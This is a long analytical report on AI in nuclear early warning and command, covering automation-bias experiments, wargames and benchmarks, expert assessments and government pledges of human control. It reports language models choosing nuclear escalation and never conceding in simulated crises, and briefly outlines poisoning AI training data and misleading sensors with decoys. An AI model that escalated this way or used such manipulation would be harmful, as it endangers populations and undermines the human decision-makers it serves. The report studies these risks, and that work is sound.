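A later experiment looked separately at cases where the AI was wrong. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to answer correctly, cadets changed their answer to match the AI's wrong one about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and experience with AI.

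Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the gap, but they couldn't prove it. The cadets were volunteers who took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians. No lives were at stake in the experiment, and it couldn't measure the opposite error, in which people miss a danger because the machine gave no warning.

Still, 8% is a lot when officers are deciding whether missiles are coming. The cadets also switched almost twice as often when they were told that the adviser, human or AI, had been tested extensively. Relying on such testing is sensible when the tests resemble the real task, but officers might hear that a nuclear warning system had passed thousands of tests that were all simulated.

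Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. People might therefore be least likely to doubt a mistake by an AI that had been right every day for ten years.

Operators can cause deaths by rejecting a computer's correct answer as well as by relying on a wrong one. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn trace these partly to faults in automated identification and partly to a habit of relying on the automatic settings. But when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's computer had correctly identified the plane as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, and the crew rejected the identification. Telling officers to be suspicious of computers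 would therefore not be enough. They need a way to check whether the computer is right, and enough time to do so.

### False data and conventional systems

An enemy could also cause an error deliberately. The RAND Corporation held three workshops on AI and nuclear war in 2017. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports that many of the experts feared an adversary could subvert even a very capable AI by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs. An attacker might poison the data by adding photographs of missile launchers labelled as lorries, so that the program later overlooks real launchers. An attacker could manipulate the inputs without changing the program, for example by using decoys that give off heat to mislead its sensors.

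Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that adversaries could use faked recordings and tailored disinformation to mislead leaders and analysts. Even if no false data reached the warning sensors, these forgeries could raise officials' estimate of the danger before any alarm sounded, making the next false alarm more convincing.

Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who used to run the Pentagon's AI centre, is also concerned about software that has no official nuclear role. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many more ordinary sensors, networks and intelligence tools feed information into them or could. Leaders may not know that AI has shaped a report in front of them.

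Suppose an image-recognition program wrongly labels a convoy as nuclear missiles leaving their base. A second program summarises the day's reports and reports the movement as fact. A third compares the summary with past crises and raises its estimate of the danger. A leader would then see three reports that support one another, all based on the same wrong label.

Armed forces already use AI in conventional targeting. Kahn and colleagues describe how an American unit of 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting operation that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) uses that war to warn against relying on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. She points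 to the American strike on 28 February that hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. The military used AI in the campaign, but that alone doesn't establish that AI caused this mistake.

Such speed would be more dangerous in a war between nuclear powers. Some missile launchers can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. Commanders who attacked these launchers within minutes of targeting software finding them might destroy nuclear weapons by accident. The other side could reasonably conclude that its enemy had begun trying to disarm it.

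### Minutes to decide

Early warning has never given leaders much time. According to the National Security Archive, infrared satellites gave the United States 25 to 30 minutes' notice of missiles from the Soviet Union, but older systems gave only three to seven minutes' notice of a launch from a submarine off the coast.

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre phoned Odom to report a missile from a submarine off Oregon. It was another false alarm. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". On another night, Odom told Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter when Odom rang back to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The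 Archive dates this call to 9 November 1979, but the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980.

AI could shorten decision time further even if missiles fly no faster. A country that believes its adversary uses AI to plan and order attacks within minutes may fear losing its own forces if it waits for confirmation. Planners may also respond to faster analysis by scheduling the decision earlier, leaving the president no extra time.

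Some evidence takes time to arrive, however fast the software is. Radar can't detect a missile launched from the other side of the world until it has climbed above the horizon. Officers needed almost six minutes to settle the alarm of November 1979, and a three-minute deadline would have forced them to decide before the conference had finished. Bruce Blair, the former missile officer, argued that American safeguards had already weakened in the late 1970s, when war plans began to include an option to launch missiles while an attack was still under way. Confirming the attack mattered less once the plans included firing before the enemy's warheads landed.

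### Tracking submarines and mobile missiles

Fear of losing its second-strike capability makes a country reluctant to wait. Submarines and mobile launchers are the hardest nuclear forces to destroy because an enemy doesn't know where they are. Underwater sensors, satellites and drones collect far more data than people can examine, and AI might pick out the faint signs of a submarine or a camouflaged launcher in it.

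To disarm an opponent, though, an attacker would have to locate nearly all of its nuclear weapons at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has ten submarines at sea and its enemy has a 90% chance of locating each one, independently of the others. The chance of locating all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Even at 99% for each submarine, there is nearly a one in ten chance that at least one escapes, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. An attacker facing odds like these would have good reason not to try.

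Geist and Lohn argue that a system for tracking submarines can be destabilising if others merely believe it works, and that a nearly effective system might be even more dangerous than one that already works. A government that thought its submarines would soon be visible might escalate first, the danger that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described. It could also put more missiles on alert, let local commanders fire without further orders, or plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicated an attack. Each of these three measures makes a false alarm more dangerous, so better tracking by one country could increase the damage done by a software fault in another.

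*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) similarly argues that most nuclear states know the risk of automation bias and will probably avoid automating warning and command much further. One exception is a state that fears an attack could destroy its ability to retaliate and thinks more automation would deter one. The states with the most reason to fear such an attack may therefore be the most willing to rely on automation.

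Experts at RAND's workshops disagreed about whether AI could do such tracking. A group of mostly nuclear specialists thought it could. Another group, which included a prominent researcher on AI-generated fakes, thought defenders would always be able to fool the software. Other participants suggested attacking the sensors and communication links instead. The workshops considered what AI might become by 2040 and did not test a real system. The argument about fear is stronger than the technical forecast, because it requires only that a government can't be sure its forces are still hidden.

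### How AI could make warning safer

The case for using AI in early warning starts from the same false alarms. In *Out of the Loop Again*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) set out the argument that more accurate warning would reduce both false alarms and the chance of missing a real attack. Better detection might also deter an enemy that hoped to strike first undetected.

Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the heat from a suspected launch with the heat from known missiles, or look for unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats. A year earlier,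 Shanahan had seen no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. The unit's plans come close to doing so, depending on how much of early warning one counts as part of those systems.

Software like this would have helped more with some of the historical alarms than with others. In 1979 and 1980, a program that compared the displays with the raw sensor data could have flagged the contradiction within seconds, although a simple rule without AI could have done the same. In 1983, a program that tracked the sun, the clouds and the satellite's position might have predicted the reflection, but only if its designers had anticipated such reflections or it had learned to report unfamiliar conditions. The moon in 1960 would have posed the same difficulty. AI could also report that a signal was unlike anything in its training data, which would be more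 useful to an officer than a confident guess.

Better analysis could also give leaders more time. If software cut the time needed to sort data from five minutes to one, a president would have four more minutes to ask questions or wait for the radars. Forden argues that the most important job of warning satellites is to reassure leaders that they are not under attack. In January 1995, Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase. Forden is fairly confident that Russia's satellites showed Yeltsin there was no wider attack. A tool that provided such reassurance sooner would make nuclear war less likely.

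Agahi points out that software able to recognise a launch may still lack the political and military context needed to decide whether the launch is a threat. A warning program could have confirmed that the Norwegian rocket was real without helping anyone work out why it had been fired.

If an AI system checks the sensors while officers can still see the original data, it adds another chance to catch a mistake. But if it merges all the data into a single assessment before anyone sees it, it could remove the safeguard that worked in 1979, when officers outside NORAD could tell that NORAD's screens were wrong because they had their own direct line to the satellites and radars.

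## Advice from AI models in a nuclear crisis

Sensors can show that missiles may be on the way, but not what the other side wants or how a leader could respond. Officials might ask a language model about both, and its answers could affect the decision even if the model had no connection to the weapons.

### How a model could influence a decision

The most ordinary use is summarising intelligence. Suppose analysts write that a rival's submarines "left port early, possibly for an exercise", and a model shortens this to "left port early". The summary is true but leaves out the possible harmless explanation. An aide with ten minutes to read fifty summaries is unlikely to open the originals.

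Officials could also ask a model how an adversary would respond to a planned move, such as flying bombers near a border. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 wargame with NATO defence attachés that explored whether AI could simulate an opposing state. A risky move looks safe if the model predicts that the rival will back down, and officials have an argument for attacking first if it predicts an attack.

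A third use is ranking options. Military staff already prepare several courses of action for a leader to compare, and a model that drafts the list affects which ones the leader sees. If several ministries used the same model, they might all recommend the same option.

Armed forces use language models, though the public examples don't show anyone consulting them about nuclear weapons. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that the American military used Anthropic's Claude during the January 2026 raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that xAI has agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems. An official who relies on a language model every day to summarize reports may well keep doing so when the reports are about a nuclear power.

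### The wargame experiments

The first well-known experiment used models that are now obsolete. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame in which copies of a single model ran eight fictional countries. Over 14 simulated days, the copies chose from 27 actions that ranged from friendly messages and trade deals to invasion and nuclear attack. Some games began peacefully, and others began with an invasion or a cyberattack. The experiment tested five models, and Discover Magazine's *AI wargames more likely to end in nuclear attack* names GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 among them. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some games ended in nuclear strikes.

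Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a more elaborate experiment with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One side had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against itself, making 21 games. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

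On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They could choose from 30 actions: eight concessions, a return to the starting positions, eleven steps from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, and ten nuclear steps. The mildest nuclear step was to announce that nuclear weapons were "under consideration", and the most severe was to attack the enemy's capital and population centres.

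Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are aimed at military targets, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, the kind that destroys cities. Each model played 14 times, counting its game against itself as two.

| Model | Reached tactical use or higher | Reached strategic threats or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
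| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a random accident in the simulation replaced the lesser step it had chosen with a more extreme one. None of the models chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

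GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in only one of its six open-ended games but in all eight games with a deadline. In one of those eight, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It also described its strikes as limited to military targets. Gemini's explanations were blunter, and in one game it threatened the other side's population centres with the words "we either win together or perish together". Claude usually justified nuclear threats as a way to show resolve. Payne (2026) remarked in *Shall we play a game?*, in the university's magazine, that there was little sense of horror in any of this.

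These explanations are useful evidence of the text a model might give an adviser, but they may not be the real causes of its choices. Payne had the models write their assessments before they chose, so the assessments could have influenced the choices, but he acknowledges that this doesn't settle whether they did.

### What "95%" means

The 95% figure has caused some confusion. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives it as the share of games in which both sides signalled that they might use nuclear weapons, as the share with threats of nuclear strikes, and as the share with tactical nuclear use. Weapons may have been fired in fewer than 95% of games. Payne's scale places a threat to destroy cities above a tactical strike, so a count of everything from tactical use upwards can include games with a threat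 but no strike.

The figure is also based on games, not individual decisions. The average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, 96% of games would include at least one. Even a 2% chance would produce a strike in almost half the games. The LessWrong forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or higher at most 11% of the time.

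The post's main complaint is about the accidents, which happened 46 times in the 21 games and could only make an action more extreme. They caused two of the three all-out wars, yet Payne wrote at one point that GPT-5.2 had "proved willing" to go that far. This is a fair criticism of the count of all-out wars, but it weakens the rest of the study less, because in those two games GPT-5.2 had already chosen, without any accident, a campaign of several tactical strikes and a final warning before a strategic attack.

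### Rules that reward escalation

The scoring is a more serious problem. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more extreme action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was bigger. A side won outright once it was five points ahead. Threats against cities gained little territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so the rules rewarded using one. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but neither side scored points for avoiding war or keeping people alive.

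The written instructions also discouraged concessions. In one crisis, the models were told that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation" and that success required nuclear action before the enemy was ready. In another, allies would desert any leader who backed down. In a contest over minerals, the side with more territory at the deadline would take everything. A player who believed these instructions would have had little reason to make a concession, so the concessions may have gone unused more because of the game's design than because of the models' own tendencies.

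Payne answers that the models behaved differently under identical instructions. In the crisis about a feared first strike, Claude opened one game by ordering its forces back to their original positions, because the intelligence had "significant gaps" and acting on it could start the war Claude was trying to prevent. In another game of the same crisis, Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn. The instructions alone can't explain that difference, but the difference doesn't show that the models would have escalated so often under neutral instructions.

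Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, came closer to testing this. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe games between two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute. The AI players set their own goals and could propose any move. At first they found ways out of the crisis, though with some nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again after the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

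This suggests that an order to win may matter more than the model's own tendencies. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they warn that their players, unlike Payne's, had neither assigned goals nor a fixed menu. They propose running a few hundred games with one model and changing these two features separately. Until that is done, we won't know how much of Payne's result comes from his rules. Real advisers also work for leaders who want to win, so a model that escalates only when given a goal could still be dangerous.

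### Wording, repetition and the country being advised

In August 2026, researchers from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test with no winner or score. They wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight models to recommend an action. They varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt to every model five times, with the answer options in random order. In 76 of the scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

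Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers about these crises, including GPT-5.2, which had reached tactical nuclear use in all its games with a deadline. Single answers aren't directly comparable with whole games, but the contrast suggests that GPT-5.2's behaviour under Payne's deadlines is a poor guide to its advice elsewhere. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

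The models' answers also varied when the same prompt was repeated. All five runs agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The Chinese model DeepSeek did this for 42% of the prompts. An aide who asked only once would see a single confident recommendation, with no sign that asking again might produce a very different one. Gemini gave the most consistent answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

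The models' advice depended more on which country they were advising than on how the scenario was worded. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, but in about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference isn't necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for two other models, with no significant effect on the remaining five. Jensen and colleagues also report that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found some models far less likely to recommend a nuclear strike when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

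Multiple-choice questions can leave out the advice a model or a person would prefer to give. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a small sample of escalation prompts, the models did so in 12 of 64 answers. Across all the subjects tested, the models' alternatives often combined options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A human adviser might also consult allies or ask for more information, but the test didn't offer those choices.

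### Imitation and the lack of real stakes

Language models learn from what people have written, and much of the writing about nuclear strategy concerns threats. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that this material contains much less about how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence requires others to believe them, while officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. A model could therefore treat statements meant to deter as accounts of how leaders decide.

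Models can also repeat history when they should act differently. League and Dawson describe Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Fiction may influence models in a similar way, since they have also learned from stories in which a crisis leads to war. None of these studies has measured fiction's influence separately.

Imitation is a plausible explanation but not a complete one, because the players in League and Dawson's first games found peaceful ways out. Later training also matters. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 showed restraint in open-ended games because OpenAI had trained it on people's ratings of its answers, which may have rewarded caution. If so, the deadlines undid much of that training's effect. Outsiders can't confirm Payne's explanation because they don't know how OpenAI trained the model.

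Another possible reason is that nothing was at stake. Payne suggests that the models lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. The nuclear policy expert Tong Zhao, quoted in Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation*, thinks models may not understand "stakes" as people do. But human players don't risk their lives in a wargame either, and League and Dawson note that such games encourage people to act more than they would in reality. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use in his study remarkably high by historical standards. A fairer comparison would be with people playing the same game, but his study had no human players.

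The best-known comparison with people is a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who gave national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne says the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* quotes the study's milder wording, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depended heavily on details of the scenario. The study also used older models, and according to Jensen and colleagues, its game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether people are less willing than models to use nuclear weapons.

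### From simulated choices to real decisions

Payne worries that models already advise human strategists and will do so more as they improve, though he doesn't expect anyone to put a chatbot in charge of missiles. He wants developers to test models under different time pressures, because a model that is cautious in an open-ended discussion may become aggressive when a decision is due. He also thinks simulations could help researchers study how crises unfold, provided they first establish where models reason as people do.

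Panda and Reddie praise the study's design and agree that it can teach us about models. But they object to treating such games as evidence about human wars, since the purpose of a wargame is to study how people make decisions. They would rather have AI write scenarios or help human players think through an enemy's likely responses. League and Dawson partly disagree because they expect people and AI to make future decisions together and think wargames should study both. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests AI could help by showing leaders where escalation tends to get out of control.

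None of these experiments measured whether a leader would follow a model's advice. The automation bias of the West Point cadets gives some reason for concern, but they were identifying aircraft, not deciding whether to start a war. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more research on how AI influences people making hard decisions. Jensen and colleagues want experts to respond to the same scenarios as the models. They also recommend testing complete systems, because a model with a ministry's own instructions and documents may behave differently from the public version.

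Researchers could test the effect of AI advice directly by giving teams of experienced officials the same crisis and the same time limit. Some teams would have only human advisers, some would also have a model set up as a defence ministry might use it, and others would have a model deliberately made more aggressive. The researchers would record each team's preferred action before and after the advice. If the aggressive model made little difference, the tendencies found in simulations would matter less. If it led teams to choose more threats or strikes, researchers could test whether a second model, a dissenting colleague or more time reduced the effect.

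Officials in such a test would still know it was a game. Armed forces could gather more evidence during their regular exercises by recording what a model recommended, what the staff passed on and what the commander ordered.

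## Published assessments of AI in nuclear command and the limits governments have set

Experiments with language models test only one way AI could affect a nuclear decision. Public assessments of the whole command system come largely from think tanks, which have published a series of them since 2018. Most of these collect experts' opinions, and they give few numerical estimates of the danger.

### The main assessments

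The earliest published assessment of AI in nuclear command came from RAND's 2017 workshops, where Geist and Lohn found that experts fell into three camps. "Complacents" thought that an AI able to upset the nuclear balance would be too hard to build. "Alarmists" thought it possible, and wanted to keep AI out of every part of nuclear war. "Subversionists" expected an enemy to trick whatever AI a country built, which could make war either more or less likely.

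Alice Saltini's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (European Leadership Network, 2023) covers China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) with funding from the German foreign ministry, covers all nine nuclear-armed countries.

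Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, reported on interviews for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. The Hess Foundation and two couples, the Krauszes and the Rothrocks, paid for the study, and Shaw and colleagues quote a book by one of these donors, Ray Rothrock. Some of the interviewees sat on NTI's board or its advisory group. These ties don't discredit the findings.

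The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) held two meetings of specialists and summarised them in *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that also supported the survey of national security practitioners, funded both meetings. The Carnegie Corporation of New York paid for Hays's study, which FAS published between the two summaries.

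Paul Scharre and Michael Depp of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published an analysis in 2024 and discussed it again in a June 2026 interview with War on the Rocks (2026).

| Assessment | Evidence | Question | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geist and Lohn | Three workshops, with 16, 19 and 15 people | Will AI steady or upset the nuclear balance by 2040? | It could do serious damage, but the experts disagreed about how |
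| European Leadership Network | Study of five countries | What risks do different kinds of AI bring? | Offers a basis for a general risk assessment |
| Su and colleagues | Official statements, policy papers and scholarship | Where could governments agree on limits? | Most accept human control, but none has fully defined it |
| Shaw and colleagues | 32 interviews | How does commercial technology, including AI, change nuclear risk? | It brings new dangers and new opportunities |
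| FAS, 2025 | Workshop with 30 people | Where would AI in nuclear command be risky? | Interest in AI is outrunning understanding of it |
| FAS, 2026 | Roundtable with over 60 people | What can AI policy learn from the nuclear age, and can AI reduce nuclear risk? | It depends on the use, so no single verdict |
| Scharre and Depp, in War on the Rocks | Their own analysis | What would AI in the chain of command do? | It brings both opportunities and risks |

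### Why a human in the loop isn't enough

A system with a human "in the loop" acts only after a person approves, while one with a human "on the loop" acts unless a person stops it. The SIPRI, NTI and FAS assessments all support human control over nuclear launches but conclude that it wouldn't be enough to prevent a mistaken launch. Shaw and colleagues call a human in the loop potentially "necessary but insufficient", because AI and other technologies can make the information people rely on less trustworthy.

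The requirement would rule out some dangerous designs, including the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, in which software could order retaliation by itself. It also gives someone like Petrov the chance to doubt an alarm. But a president who approved a launch because of a false report would still meet the requirement. One of NTI's interviewees feared "good decisions based on bad information".

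Another interviewee described how this might happen without any enemy deception. A language model can produce a long, polished briefing in seconds. A president who receives one may assume that experienced staff have weighed the evidence, because in the past only people could have written it. The president might never have practised such a decision, and would have little reason to ask whether a person or a model drafted the briefing.

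Too little time can also reduce human approval to a formality. In May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, one of them at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The adviser had an interest in making India look reckless, so the figure may not be reliable. But even with a minute, a person could do little more than accept or reject what a screen showed.

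A slower danger is that people lose the skills they need to catch a mistake. Participants in the 2025 FAS workshop worried that officers who leave the analysis to machines for years will no longer be able to do it themselves. An officer who has never had to interpret radar data can't use it to check a program's conclusion, even if the data is still available.

Saltini and a co-author argued in 2024 that promises of human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety" unless benchmarks and rules accompany them. The promises do forbid a fully automatic launch, so this is too strong if it means they achieve nothing. But it is fair in cases where a person makes the decision and software has determined what that person knows.

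### How far AI has already entered nuclear command

The assessments seem to contradict each other about the current use of AI in nuclear operations. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks that bringing AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work, though work continued on some projects, such as protecting nuclear command networks from hackers. Three months later, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described the use of AI in nuclear operations as "an emerging reality".

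Much of this difference comes from what each side counts as nuclear. Isabelle Williams, who wrote the NTI article, includes intelligence analysis, targeting, cyber operations and decision support, and points to their use in Ukraine and Iran. Scharre and Depp treat intelligence and planning as priorities that have taken precedence over nuclear projects. A program that sorted satellite images for the war in Iran would therefore support both accounts, because it has no official nuclear role but could also sort the images that a president sees in a nuclear crisis.

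The word "AI" causes similar confusion. According to FAS's 2025 workshop report, the United States already uses "classic AI", meaning programs that follow rules people wrote, to combine early-warning data from several command centres. It is probably also exploring programs that learn from data, though the workshop participants didn't know whether these included the kind behind chatbots. Four months later, Su and colleagues wrote that nobody had directly linked AI to the early-warning systems that countries need in order to launch their missiles before enemy warheads land. Both statements could be true if the second uses "AI" only for programs that learn from data.

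China uses the term "nuclear command, control and communications" mainly for command-and-control software, a much narrower meaning than the American one. A claim that one country has put more AI into its nuclear command than the other may therefore reflect only this difference in definition.

American plans for AI in nuclear command are better documented than its actual use. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", as Hays reports. But participants in the 2025 FAS workshop thought much of the American system was too old to run modern AI. The public evidence is consistent with simple automation inside early warning and newer AI in the intelligence and planning work around it. There is no confirmed case of a language model in the launch process.

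### Which uses the experts would accept

Participants in the 2026 FAS roundtable listed eight possible uses of AI: weapons research, monitoring, advice to decision-makers, war planning, communications, maintenance, force management and force direction. They saw weapons research as one of the less risky uses and advice to decision-makers as one of the most dangerous. Force direction could mean anything from more reliable communications to a fully automated launch, so a single risk rating for it would be meaningless.

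Participants in the 2025 workshop gave reasons for a similar ranking. They thought AI worked best where the stakes were low, success was easy to measure, real data existed and people could check the results. If a program predicts that a cooling pump at a missile base will fail next month, technicians can open the pump, check the prediction and replace the part, and a wrong prediction wastes an afternoon. But nobody can check a prediction that an enemy will back down after a nuclear threat until the threat has been made.

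FAS's publications disagree about the stakes of using AI in early warning. The 2025 workshop report lists early warning among the "low-stakes" uses, at least where simple AI combines data from several sources. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, an FAS policy memo from the same month, groups it with decision support as a use with much higher stakes. Participants in 2026 also thought AI might increase the danger of an accidental error in early warning. The memo is more convincing because, although a simple, familiar program may be less likely to fail in a surprising way, a false warning is just as dangerous whichever program produces it.

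All the recent assessments allow that AI could reduce nuclear risk. NTI's interviewees hoped it would make warnings more reliable. Shaw and colleagues suggest having several different models vote on each warning, though this helps only if the models make different mistakes. AI might also suggest compromises that tired negotiators had missed. At RAND's third workshop, one group made the deliberately provocative suggestion that an AI could monitor an arms control treaty and rule on violations without human input. The 2026 roundtable favoured more modest uses, such as finding software flaws and checking compliance with treaties.

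Supporters of AI often say that it could give a president more time to decide, but participants in the 2025 workshop pointed out that there were other ways to gain time, some of which might be safer. A country could, for example, drop its plans to launch before enemy warheads land and rely on submarines to retaliate later. This would give its leaders hours instead of minutes without any new software. It would also put land-based missiles at greater risk, which is one reason governments resist it. FAS recommends comparing AI with such alternatives before adopting it, and found no agreed American method for doing so.

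The 2026 participants worried about speed even where AI worked well. One panellist argued that delay can calm a crisis, because slow diplomacy between people gives both sides time for restraint.

### What expert opinion cannot show

Secrecy limits all of these assessments. The 2025 FAS workshop was unclassified, so officials who knew the details of nuclear command could not discuss them. Outsiders could speak freely but had to infer much of what they said from budgets, speeches and old equipment. Readers can learn from these assessments how a program might mislead an officer, but not whether an officer in Omaha or Moscow already uses that program.

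The five reports' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on one another and may have consulted people from the same small field. Su and colleagues cite the European Leadership Network's study, the FAS memo and a paper by the Future of Life Institute. Hays cites Geist and Lohn. RAND and FAS both held all their meetings in the United States.

NTI and FAS also describe a range of opinions without counting how many people held each one. Shaw and colleagues generally write that "several" or "multiple" interviewees raised a concern, which could mean four of the 32 or twenty. They call their report a description of the responses, not a consensus. RAND at least recorded the disagreements at its workshops, but it held them before modern language models existed.

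The assessments give no probabilities, so it is impossible to say how much AI adds to the existing danger. A government could not use them to find out whether a new warning program would raise the yearly chance of accidental war from, say, 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, or lower it to 1 in 2,000. The case against relying only on a human in the loop is stronger, because anyone can check its reasoning without knowing any probabilities.

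### What governments have promised

The United States has made the most detailed promise. Its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, a statement of government policy, said that a human would stay in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. General Cotton repeated this wording in 2025, so the promise still held after a change of president. The word "informing" makes the promise broad enough to cover early warning and intelligence. But the review doesn't list the critical actions, and a president could change the policy without Congress's approval.

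Britain and France joined the United States in a similar promise in July 2022, in a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The paper is not legally binding. When asked in 2025 about AI in nuclear command, the British defence ministry said only that research was under way to identify and reduce the risks of AI in "sensitive applications".

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a statement, call it "a valuable first step". The statement covers less than the American promise because it mentions only the decision. A government could let software assess an attack, recommend a response and transmit the order, and still claim to have complied. The two presidents didn't sign a treaty or agree on inspections.

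Four nuclear-armed countries (the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan) endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" at a 2024 summit on military AI. It calls for human control and involvement in decisions about nuclear weapons but is not legally binding.

In 2023, the United States sought support for a declaration on responsible military AI that originally included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. Officials from countries without nuclear weapons objected, and the sentence was removed. According to Su and colleagues, these officials feared that a promise to leave the decision to humans might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate.

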